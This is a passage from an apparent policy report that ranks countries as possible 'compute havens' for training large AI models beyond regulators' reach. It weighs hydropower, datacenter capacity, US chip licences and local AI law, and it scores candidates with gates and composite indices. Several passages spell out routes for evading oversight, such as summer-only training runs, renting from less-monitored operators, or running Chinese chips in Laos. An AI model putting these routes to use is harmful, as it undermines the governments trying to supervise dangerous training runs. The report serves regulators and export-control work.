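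The low prices come from dams on rivers fed by snow and glaciers. The Naryn in Kyrgyzstan and the Vakhsh in Tajikistan carry several times as much water in early summer as in January. Demand peaks in winter, and Kyrgyzstan uses about twice as much electricity on a cold winter day as on a summer day.

Large reservoirs can store some of the summer water for winter. Kyrgyzstan's main one, Toktogul, holds up to 19.5 billion cubic metres, but in several recent springs its level has fallen close to the point where the turbines have to stop. Farmers downstream in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan also need the water in summer for irrigation, which limits how much Kyrgyzstan can save for winter. Its neighbours therefore send it electricity in winter in exchange for water later.

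Kyrgyzstan now imports roughly a fifth of its electricity. In August 2023 the government declared an energy emergency that was to last until the end of 2026. In the autumn of 2025, it told public offices to switch off their lights in the evening and restaurants to close early. The energy minister also said that the country's cryptocurrency mines had stopped working. A 100 MW datacenter would add about 5% to national consumption, so the government would have to import more electricity or ration other customers further.

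Tajikistan's shortage is older and more severe. In most winters, the state utility limits supply outside the main cities to certain hours of the day. In summer, the country has often had more water than it could use and has let some flow past the turbines.

Each country is counting on one very large dam:

| | Kambarata-1, Kyrgyzstan | Rogun, Tajikistan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1,860 MW | About 3,780 MW |
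| Status | Early works | Two units running since 2018 and 2019, well below full power |
| Expected dates | First unit around 2028 at the earliest, completion in the 2030s | Completion in the 2030s |
| Claims on the power | Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are partners in the project | Exports planned to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and South Asia |

Both projects date from the Soviet period and have missed many deadlines. The exports also reduce the surplus, so neither dam is likely to provide 100 MW of firm power for a datacenter by 2029.

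Neither country has a publicly documented AI datacenter of even a few tens of megawatts under construction. Tajikistan has the more ambitious AI programme. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2022, proposed a UN resolution on AI in Central Asia that the General Assembly passed in 2025, and set up a technology zone called Area AI in Dushanbe. Its officials present hydropower as a clean source of electricity for AI. Tajikistan does not appear to have an AI law in force.

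Kyrgyzstan has gone further in law with its Digital Code, which the president signed in 2025. The code's chapter on AI sets extra requirements for systems that could cause serious harm. As in Kazakhstan, these requirements do not depend on how much compute was used to train the system.

### Uzbekistan's tax holiday

Uzbekistan has made the most explicit offer to AI companies. In late 2025, it promised to exempt foreign investors from taxes and customs duties until 2040 if they put at least $100 million into AI and datacenter projects in Karakalpakstan, a dry and thinly populated region near the Aral Sea. They would also pay $50 per MWh for electricity, compared with about $80 for an ordinary business.

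The $100 million minimum investment is very low for an AI datacenter. It pays for less than 3 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. The tax holiday could therefore attract small operators, who are less likely than Amazon or Microsoft to check what their customers are doing. The customs exemption may be worth more than the cheap power, since servers make up most of a datacenter's cost.

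Uzbekistan's power system is stronger than those of its mountain neighbours but also runs short in winter. It generates more than 80 TWh a year, mostly from gas. Its gas fields are declining, and in January 2023 a severe cold spell left homes and businesses short of gas and electricity. Later that year, the country began importing gas from Russia. Saudi and Emirati companies have since built several gigawatts of solar and wind power there, which saves gas but contributes little on windless winter evenings.

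The best-documented AI-ready project is a small datacenter, about 12 MW, that the Saudi company DataVolt has been building in Tashkent. Filled with modern AI chips, it would need about eight months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, or about eleven if the 12 MW includes cooling. DataVolt has also announced much larger sites, which count here only as announced capacity.

Lawmakers have added AI provisions to existing laws instead of writing a separate statute. The provisions concern uses of AI, such as labelling its output and protecting personal data, so they would not affect someone who trained a model and kept it private. The table gives local scores for all four countries. The zeros for inspection are provisional, because little public evidence about enforcement exists in any language.

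| | Coverage of training | Inspection and punishment | Cooperation with other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tajikistan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uzbekistan | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four were founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is the main reason for the 1s in the last column.

### Fibre routes and chip licences

Most of the region's internet traffic leaves through Kazakhstan and Russia. Kazakhstan also has overland links to China. Kyrgyzstan connects to Kazakhstan and China, while Uzbekistan depends heavily on Kazakhstan. Tajikistan sends traffic through Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and China, and its government routes international connections through a state-run switching centre. All four countries can provide the 1 Gbit/s that a training site needs.

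Kazakhstan has two separate routes for inference traffic, one through Russia and one through China, and customers in Europe or the United States may distrust both. Kazakhtelecom and an Azerbaijani partner plan to lay a cable of about 380 km across the Caspian Sea. Traffic could then continue through Georgia to Europe, avoiding both Russia and China. *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors* (Cutler, 2025) says the government has begun to link its AI plans to such projects. Kazakhstan is also discussing a separate Caspian cable with Russia, but that would not help customers who want to avoid Russian networks.

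Kazakhstan's government wants to cut the network delay for Data Center Valley from 80 to 57 milliseconds, according to the Prime Minister's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds Meeting on Implementation of Presidential Instructions*. Cutting the delay by that much is equivalent to removing about 2,300 km of cable, but it matters only for inference.

Chips are a much tighter constraint than cables. All four countries are in Country Group D, so advanced AI chips need a US licence even when the customer is local. Therefore, the United States decides whether a large datacenter with American chips can open there.

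The licence for Firebird shows that Washington will approve a large shipment to Kazakhstan. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project* (2026) reports that US officials attended the opening of Firebird's Armenian site. According to Cutler, Kazakhstan has tried to reassure Washington by stressing security and transparency.

Washington has good reasons to be cautious about licensing large clusters in the region. Goods can move between Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia without ordinary customs checks because all three belong to the Eurasian Economic Union. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned the Kyrgyz bank Keremet for helping Russia evade restrictions. A licence for a large cluster therefore looks much less likely in Kyrgyzstan than in Kazakhstan. Uzbekistan is outside the union, which should make a licence easier to obtain there.

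If China Energy wanted to run its own AI chips in Data Center Valley, it would need a US licence because it has a Chinese parent. It could avoid this by using Chinese chips, if enough were available, or by supplying only electricity. The analyst should find out which role China Energy is negotiating for, because the United States would lose most of its influence over the site if a Chinese operator ran a hall full of Chinese chips there.

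### Which states could host a large run

The table treats a large run as one that performs 10²⁶ FLOP within about three months.

| | December 2026 | By 2029 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | No | Probably | Construction delays and winter power |
| Uzbekistan | No | Possibly | No large site under construction |
| Tajikistan | No | Very unlikely | No large site, and winter rationing |
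| Kyrgyzstan | No | Very unlikely | Power shortages and the need for a US licence |

Firebird's 45,000 licensed chips would be enough to justify Kazakhstan's place in the table, whether or not the 1 GW target is met. Even a two-year delay would put them in operation before the end of 2029. But a developer hoping to avoid American oversight would gain little from that building, because Firebird is a US company and needs further US licences to expand.

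Winter shortages don't rule out Tajikistan, because a 100 MW site needs only about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and the country often has spare water in June and July. A commercial operator would not leave more than $2 billion of servers idle all winter, but a government or a well-funded group that wanted one particular model might. Running only in summer would be harder in Kyrgyzstan, which tries to save its summer water for winter. In both countries, the lack of datacenters and chips is a bigger obstacle than winter shortages. A large delivery of servers to either country should get an export-control officer's attention at any time of year.

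## The Gulf states, Ethiopia, Bhutan and Laos

Most of the candidates so far are in the ranking because they have cheap hydropower. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would top a ranking by datacenter capacity, though both are deserts and power in Dubai costs more than the US average. Ethiopia, Bhutan and Laos have large dams and would qualify on hydropower alone, but they have almost no AI chips.

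### Gulf datacenters and their power

The six Gulf states had 1,055.5 MW of operating datacenter capacity in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), which summarises a report by a regional industry association. The UAE had the most, at 475.8 MW, so Saudi Arabia must have had less than that. These figures cover all datacenters, only some of which contain AI chips.

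| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Operating capacity | 475.8 MW | Less than 475.8 MW |
| Under construction | 416.5 MW | 485.9 MW |
| Largest announced AI plan | 5 GW | More than 6 GW |
| Power price per MWh | About $70 in Abu Dhabi, $110 in Dubai | About $48 (industrial tariff) |

Abu Dhabi's power price is only $5 below the US figure of $75, a saving that offsets about two weeks of delay. Developers go there because the government can connect a large site quickly. A 5 GW campus would still strain the grid. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Demand also peaks in summer, when air conditioners run all day and a datacenter needs the most cooling.

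Saudi Arabia's planned 6 GW belongs to Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that in September Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 MW, or 1% of the plan.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have good network links. Several large subsea cables land at Fujairah, on the UAE's east coast, and Saudi Arabia has landing points on the Red Sea and the Gulf. Both countries pass the tests for training and inference, but many of their cable routes run through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz, where repair ships may be unable to work during a conflict. Cable breaks in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic across the region in September 2025.

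Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a law that sets duties for training large models. The UAE has a data protection law and a voluntary AI charter, and Dubai's financial free zone has rules on AI systems that process personal data. Saudi Arabia has voluntary ethics principles. In 2025 it published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some datacenters operate under a foreign state's law, much like Kazakhstan's proposed data embassies. Both countries get 0 for coverage of training, 0 for inspection and 1 for cooperation, although the United States would give the UAE a 2 for cooperation because of its help with chips.

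### How far Stargate UAE has got

The UAE and the United States agreed in May 2025 to build a 1 GW datacenter as part of a 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. OpenAI will use the 1 GW datacenter, called Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project.

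In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's operating capacity as zero. It projected that two 100 MW buildings would open in December and that the full gigawatt would be running by January 2028. But its latest satellite image was a year old and showed only those two buildings, partly built. The December date was based on a comparison with a similar datacenter in Ajman, which was more than a year late.

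Al Bayan also gives 200 MW for the last quarter of 2026, followed by 250 MW every quarter. At that pace, the site would reach 1 GW around the end of 2027. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW in 2026, which looks unachievable with two 100 MW buildings. The ranking should therefore record zero operating capacity, 200 MW under construction and 4,800 MW announced. The UAE's 416.5 MW under construction may already include the 200 MW, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

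Even the first two buildings would be the largest AI site in any candidate country. Epoch AI estimates that they will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The full gigawatt of capacity could perform the same computation in less than two days.

Smaller Emirati sites matter more to someone who wants chips now. Khazna, which runs 60% of the country's operating capacity, has handed over the first 20 MW at Ajman to a customer. If that phase were filled with modern chips, it would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Khazna has already allocated all the capacity it has under construction, so a newcomer would struggle to rent space from it. In July 2026, a local company opened a datacenter in Ras Al Khaimah that rents out Nvidia B200s. The Chinese company Alibaba has run a second datacenter in Dubai since October 2025. An analyst should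 find out how many chips these two datacenters have and who uses them, because neither operator is as closely tied to Washington as G42.

### Conditions on the chips

The United States supplied the chips in exchange for political and technical commitments. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American datacenters. In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (US Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

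A gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 such chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so each company's allowance would use about 70 MW. That is small compared with the plans for 5 or 6 GW, but enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements so that other companies would know what to build. Public documents only outline the main checks.

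| Check | Who runs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the 2025 approvals | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Security and reporting by G42 and Humain |
| Export control officer in the UAE | BIS, with Emirati authorities | Diversion of sensitive goods |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42, with guidance from both governments | Access to sites and systems, staff screening, activity logs |
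| Common operating picture | G42, voluntarily | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Joint working group | Both governments | Progress on the 2025 agreement |

G42 runs the two checks that come closest to the chips, the common operating picture and the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says the common operating picture will verify the chips' location and use cryptography to track the work they do. The company is still piloting it, and Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called it a voluntary framework. The Regulated Technology Environment is already operating, according to a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Neither government has disclosed whether US officials can inspect the raw records or see only what G42 chooses to show them, which determines how much they can learn from these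 systems.

The United States relaxed the licensing rules for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from Group D to Group A:5, which is for close partners. AI chips sent there still need a licence unless they go to the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, or one of eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations don't count as part of the government. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption and remains in Group D.

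The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only until April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply again if they haven't become US companies by then. This gives the US government strong leverage over them for now, and if they do become US companies, it will also have jurisdiction over them as operators. The exemption doesn't override US rules on particular customers and uses, such as November's rule on remote access.

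All of these checks concern who uses the chips, and none of the published ones covers whether a model is dangerous. A 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft sets standards for "responsible AI", according to the UAE Embassy, but it binds the two companies and gives no other regulator a right to inspect. As with Crusoe's site in Paraguay, a European regulator with doubts about a training run would have to go through the companies involved or the US government.

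Konstantin Pilz, an AI chip researcher, told the AI news site Transformer in late 2024 that the United States loses influence over responsible use as more compute moves abroad. The later conditions partly address that concern, since a private group that wanted to hide from Washington would be foolish to rent from G42. They help much less if a government is worried about the safety of an approved American customer.

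### The war and Carnegie's two scenarios

The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model, but that ranking excludes the effects of the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled those effects separately, using two sets of assumptions for the same 100 MW site.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
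| Rise in capital costs other than IT | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Lifetime value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. An 18-month delay alone would drop it only to fourth, so higher construction and insurance costs account for much of the fall.

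The insurance assumptions may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. At Epoch AI's costs, 100 MW of IT power requires an investment of $3.8 billion. Insuring all of it at 5% would cost $190 million a year, which is nearly a month's revenue. The prolonged scenario assumes $38 million. An owner would probably insure only part of the site, and prices may have fallen since, but the model also leaves out what happens if a missile hits the building.

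Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon datacenters in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. The site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also come under attack.

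The UAE is now likely to spread the rest of the 5 GW project across the country instead of building one campus. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 insists work is progressing as planned, and people close to the project expect the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection.

For the first 200 MW, this looks closer to the short-war scenario. The other 4,800 MW could easily do worse, because new sites need new plans, grid connections and defences. Dispersal would also make oversight harder, because inspectors would have to visit many sites instead of one. An underground hall would be hard to see in the satellite images that analysts use to estimate cooling capacity.

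### Ethiopia: a new dam with many customers

Ethiopia opened the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025. It can generate up to 5,150 MW, but the river doesn't carry enough water to run all the turbines year-round. The expected output is about 15.8 TWh a year, an average of 1,800 MW, which in theory would supply 18 datacenters of 100 MW each.

Others have strong claims on this power. About half of Ethiopia's people still have no electricity. Supplying 60 million of them with a modest 200 kilowatt-hours a year would take 12 TWh, or three-quarters of the dam's output. Ethiopia also exports to Djibouti, Sudan and Kenya, which has a 25-year contract for up to 400 MW at about $65 per MWh.

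Bitcoin miners have paid about half as much, roughly $32 per MWh. By 2025, they had contracts for some 600 MW and used nearly a third of the electricity that the state power company sold. The company then stopped accepting new miners because it had no capacity left. An AI developer could probably get 100 MW if the government wanted the project, but it shouldn't count on the miners' price, because Kenya pays twice as much.

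Ethiopia's existing datacenters are small and mostly serve banks, phone companies and government offices. No AI site of even a few tens of megawatts is publicly documented. Many of the mining companies are Chinese and would need a US licence to replace their machines with American AI chips. Local companies might need one too. The State Department restricted arms exports to Ethiopia in 2021, during the war in Tigray, and BIS follows the State Department's list in deciding which countries belong in Group D:5. An analyst would need to confirm Ethiopia's current status before assuming that chips can be exported there freely.

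Most of Ethiopia's international traffic leaves through Djibouti, where many subsea cables land, and other routes run through Kenya and Sudan. These routes are enough for training. Inference is harder to support because the government has repeatedly shut down the internet during conflicts, and a second cable would not keep a datacenter online during a shutdown.

Ethiopia adopted a national AI policy and a data protection law in 2024, but neither sets safety duties for training. It gets 0 for coverage and 0 for inspection. Its biggest limitation is the lack of an AI datacenter. With one, its large dam and weak rules would make it a serious candidate.

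### Bhutan: a surplus that disappears in winter

Bhutan has about 3,500 MW of hydropower, including the 1,020 MW Punatsangchhu-II plant, which became fully operational in 2025. India financed most of the large dams and buys the summer surplus at roughly $25 to $55 per MWh, depending on the plant. Bhutan's own heavy industry has paid around $20 to $25 per MWh, among the lowest prices in any candidate country.

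Most of Bhutan's hydropower plants have little storage, so their output follows the rivers. In winter it falls to about a fifth of capacity (700 MW), while peak demand is around 1,000 MW, so Bhutan imports about 300 MW from India in the coldest months. A new 100 MW datacenter would raise those imports by a third, and the winter power would come at Indian prices. New dams are under construction, but they will depend on the same seasonal rivers.

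Bhutan's government has adapted to this pattern by mining Bitcoin. Its sovereign wealth fund, Druk Holding and Investments, began mining around 2019 and later partnered with Bitdeer, a Singapore-based mining company. Bitdeer's two sites, at Gedu and Jigmeling, have power connections totaling about 600 MW. Miners can switch off in winter at little cost, unlike a company with paying AI customers.

A group that needed only a single training run could train in summer and shut down before the rivers fell, as in Tajikistan. Bhutan would be the easier choice of the two because it already has large grid connections and, like Paraguay, is outside Country Group D. Its Bitcoin mines would first need converting, though.

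Bhutan has no AI law and scores 0 for both coverage and inspection. Its planned special region at Gelephu, on the Indian border, has its own legal system, with many laws copied from Singapore and financial rules from Abu Dhabi. The region could write its own AI rules, strict or loose, without waiting for the national parliament.

Nearly all of Bhutan's internet traffic passes through India. That is enough for training but fails the test for inference unless the routes stay separate inside India. India also buys Bhutan's power in summer and sells it power in winter, so it could put a great deal of pressure on a site it disliked.

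### Laos: dams that belong to the neighbours' grids

Laos has roughly 12 GW of generating capacity, mostly hydropower, and exports about four-fifths of its electricity. Thailand buys the most, under contracts that often last 25 years or more, and has agreed to pay roughly $65 to $90 per MWh for power from the large Mekong dams. Vietnam and Cambodia also buy Laotian power.

Many Lao dams send their power straight to Thailand on dedicated lines. The Lao grid can't use that electricity, and in the dry season the country has to import power from its neighbours. Committed exports therefore account for most of the apparent surplus. A datacenter would have to compete for what is left or pay at least what Thailand pays, which would put its power price close to the American one.

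Laos's treatment of crypto miners shows how quickly its government can change policy. It licensed miners in 2021, when it had power to spare, and their use peaked at 500 MW. By late 2025 their use had fallen to about 150 MW, and the government planned to cut them off in early 2026. Officials thought mining created little value for the country and wanted to give the power to AI datacenters, metal refineries and electric vehicles. The 150 MW would be enough for one large AI site, though no such site is publicly known to be under construction.

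Overland cables connect Laos to Thailand, Vietnam, China and Cambodia, so it passes the test for training and could pass the one for inference. Laos has no binding AI law and gets 0 for coverage and inspection. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has published a voluntary guide to AI governance.

Laos is in Country Group D, and its land border with China would make the US government wary of licensing chip exports there. A Chinese operator could avoid the need for a US licence by using Chinese chips, and China Southern Power Grid holds a majority stake in the company that runs the Lao high-voltage network. For an export-control office, a server shipment to Laos is therefore mainly a smuggling risk, but a treaty body should also watch for a Chinese-run datacenter there.

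### Which criterion removes each country

Brazil and Malaysia, both larger countries, would also appear on a list that started from datacenter capacity. This report excludes Brazil because its data protection authority has shown that it will intervene in training. In 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data. Malaysia is excluded because it is one of the five countries that November's US chip rule singled out, which the Bureau of Industry and Security chose based on the risk of chips being diverted.

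The table gives the main reason for removing each of the other five, and the change that would bring it back.

| Country | Criterion that removes it | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Regulation: the United States controls the chips and much of the operation | Weaker US checks, or large clusters outside the approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Regulation: every large shipment needs a US licence | An exemption like the UAE's without close monitoring |
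| Ethiopia | Datacenter capacity: no large AI site | A large delivery of AI chips |
| Bhutan | Power: a winter deficit. For a single summer run, datacenter capacity | AI-ready buildings at the mining sites |
| Laos | Power: most of the surplus is under contract to its neighbours | A firm supply contract for an AI site |

The Gulf states are unsuitable as compute havens only for developers trying to evade the US government. Another government that wants safety rules for American developers should still count them as possible havens, because it would have no more control over a training run in Abu Dhabi than over one in Texas.

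## Combining the measures and testing the ranking

Each candidate now has a power price, a count of AI chips, a network test and two sets of regulation marks. To turn these into one ranking, the analyst has to put them on a common scale and decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It explains how to build a composite score, a single number made by scaling several measures and averaging them.

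### Putting the measures on one scale

Dollars and chips can't be added together until they are on the same scale. The usual formula gives every measure a value from 0 to 1:

score = (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)

"Best" here means most useful to someone looking for a haven, so a low price and weak rules both score high. If prices run from $25 to $115 per MWh, a price of $48.91 scores (48.91 − 115) ÷ (25 − 115), or 0.73.

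Many indices set the ends of their scale at the worst and best values among the countries being compared. The OECD handbook warns that a single extreme value can then distort the other scores. Scores can also mislead when the list is short. If the United Arab Emirates had the highest price of five finalists, it would score 0 for paying $70, even though that is $5 less than the US figure. Fixed end points avoid both problems and keep old and new scores comparable. The example below uses $25, Kazakhstan's offer to investors, and $115, the EU average for heavy industry.

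The choice of scaling formula usually matters less than the choice of measures. The *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026) covers 24 countries and tests 46 alternative versions of its index. Rankings from three other scaling methods had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Dropping the governance measures cut the correlation to 0.68 and moved Nigeria ten places. A ranking of compute havens is likely to have the same weakness, because its regulation scores are its least certain data.

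### Sum, geometric mean or gate

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In both cases the weights add up to 1.

weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × s₄^w₄

The table applies both formulas to two invented countries, with equal weights.

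| | Power | Datacenters | Connectivity | Weak rules | Weighted sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Country A has cheap power and little regulation, but almost no datacenter capacity. It scores the same as Country B under the weighted sum, but much lower under the geometric mean.

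Countries with uneven scores can move many places when the formula changes. In the OECD handbook's example, a technology index of 23 countries, South Korea comes fifth with a weighted sum and sixteenth with a geometric mean. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) ranks ten countries by wellbeing using several methods. One country with a high income and a badly damaged environment came first under one method and last or nearly last under several others. Three countries with balanced scores moved no more than two places.

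The choice of formula probably matters for this ranking because the candidates are so uneven. Ethiopia, for example, has one of the largest dams in Africa but no documented AI datacenter. The choice hardly matters in some other indexes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a correlation of 0.98 between its rankings by the two formulas.

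A geometric mean only reduces the problem. Country A, at 0.39, would still rank above a country that scored 0.35 on everything, even if Country A had too few chips to train the model in question. A gate prevents this by removing any candidate that falls below a set minimum, whatever its other scores.

### Why gates should come first

A compute haven must have both weak rules and the ability to host a large workload. Averaging the two is misleading because a high score on one can offset the lack of the other. Pass/fail gates avoid this and also give a reason for each exclusion. If a candidate is excluded because it has no AI chips yet, a regulator can watch for shipments, but would not know to do this from a composite score of 0.41.

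In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the same order in a global model of where to build datacenters. They first removed locations where the cost of capital exceeded the expected return, then looked for the cheapest combination of the remaining sites.

The main objection to gates is that they turn small differences into large ones. A country with 31 MW of AI computing fails a 32 MW gate, although the true figure could easily be 35 MW. A developer might also reach the threshold by linking two smaller sites. A gate designed for one kind of actor can also mislead about another. For example, Qu and colleagues' financial screen mainly removed parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe, but a government that wanted its own model could build in such places at a loss.

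These are good reasons to set gates low and to treat doubtful cases as unresolved instead of failing them. The analyst should also repeat the ranking with each gate halved and then doubled. A weighted sum also has hidden thresholds, since the weights determine how much cheap power can make up for missing chips.

### Applying the gates to twelve countries

The worked example is for a British or European regulator worried about a private group from a country outside Group D. The group wants to train one model with 10²⁶ FLOP within three months and keep it to itself. The Gulf states, which are off the list for an American regulator, go back on it for this one.

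At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the run needs about 38,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 32 MW of IT power, or 42 MW with overhead. For 2029, the chip gate counts sites already under construction and chips the United States has approved.

| Gate | Minimum | Fails in December 2026 | Fails in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 42 MW for three months in a row | Kyrgyzstan | Kyrgyzstan |
| Network | A link of 1 Gbit/s | None | None |
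| Local rules | No enforced duty that covers this training run | None | None |
| AI chips | 32 MW of IT power | Paraguay, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Bhutan, Laos | Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Bhutan, Laos |
| Unresolved | | Iceland, Norway, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Iceland |

The power results are judgements. Tajikistan and Bhutan pass because the group could train in summer, and Laos passes because it planned to take 150 MW back from cryptocurrency miners. Kyrgyzstan fails because it imports electricity and saves its summer water for winter. Iceland and Norway pass the local-rules gate because even the EU AI Act probably wouldn't cover a model that its developer never offered in Europe.

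No country clearly passes all four gates today. Norway's site at Glomfjord, with perhaps 21 MW of IT power, is too small and would need four and a half months for the run. TikTok's site at Hamar is much larger, but it is unclear whether it has suitable chips. In the UAE, the 20 MW at Ajman is also too small, and the first two Stargate buildings were due to open this month. Iceland and Saudi Arabia have no reliable public count of AI chips. Scoring these four countries against each other now would be pointless, because the most important number, the AI chip count, is missing for each.

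Kazakhstan, Norway, Paraguay, Saudi Arabia and the UAE should pass by 2029. This list doesn't depend much on the exact gate, because each of the five should have at least 70 MW of IT power, while the largest documented site in any country that fails, in Tashkent, has at most 12 MW. Today's result depends more on it, since halving the gate to 16 MW would let Norway pass.

Better algorithms could make the gate too high. If they continue to have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a developer in December 2029 will need only a sixteenth of today's compute for the same performance. The gate would then fall to 2 MW, and Uzbekistan would pass it. A regulator who cares about what a model can do should use the lower gate, but one enforcing a legal threshold should keep the higher one.

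### Scoring the five that remain

The table gives scores for 2029. A "J" marks a score that rests on a judgement.

| | AI chips | Local rules | Foreign reach | Price | Composite score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 1.00 J | 0.83 J | 0.67 J | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.70 J | 0.83 J | 0.67 J | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.93 | 0.50 J | 0.33 J | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| UAE | 1.00 | 0.83 J | 0.33 J | 0.50 | 0.67 |
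| Norway | 0.71 J | 0.50 J | 0.67 J | 0.76 | 0.66 |

For chips, a site with 118,000 H100-equivalents (100 MW of IT power) scores 1. Extra chips don't raise the score, because a site of that size can already finish the run in a month. Kazakhstan's score comes from Firebird's export licence, and the UAE's from Epoch AI's estimate for the first two Stargate buildings. Paraguay's score assumes that Crusoe reaches its planned 106 MW by 2029, and Saudi Arabia's that Humain installs all the chips the US government has allowed it to buy. Norway's assumes that the 100 MW under construction at Narvik includes cooling. All five scores also assume that the builders finish on time.

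The local rules score is 1 minus the share of the six possible marks that a country has for coverage, inspection and cooperation, so weak rules score high. Paraguay has one mark, which gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Foreign reach uses the same formula with the marks for chips, operator and market. Paraguay and Norway have two marks each because American companies will operate or use their sites. Saudi Arabia has two because its chips need a US licence. Kazakhstan and the UAE have four each, two for the chips and two for the operator. The UAE's operator mark assumes that G42 remains bound by its commitments to Washington.

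The prices are of different kinds, though none is a judgement. Paraguay's comes from a contract, Saudi Arabia's from a tariff, Kazakhstan's from an offer to investors and Norway's from a national average. The UAE's is an approximate price for Abu Dhabi.

Without the gates, the same method gives a misleading ranking for today. Paraguay, which has almost no AI chips, would score 0.56 and rank above Norway, which has the chips at Glomfjord but would score 0.53.

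### Changing the weights and the formula

People usually read the weights in a sum as degrees of importance, so the OECD handbook stresses that they work as exchange rates. Equal weights set rates that few regulators would choose on purpose. A price cut of $10 per MWh counts as much as 11 MW of AI computing, and one regulation mark counts as much as 17 MW. A country that gained a mark for cooperation by signing a declaration would therefore fall as far as one that lost 17 MW of chips.

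A more sensible set of weights for this regulator is 40% for chips, 30% local rules, 20% foreign reach and 10% price, though this is still a judgement. A $10 price cut then counts as much as about 3 MW. The table shows how the ranking changes with these weights and four other versions.

| Version | Paraguay | Saudi Arabia | Kazakhstan | UAE | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
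| Regulator's weights | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Half the weight on price | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Local rules left out | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| US reach counted once | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

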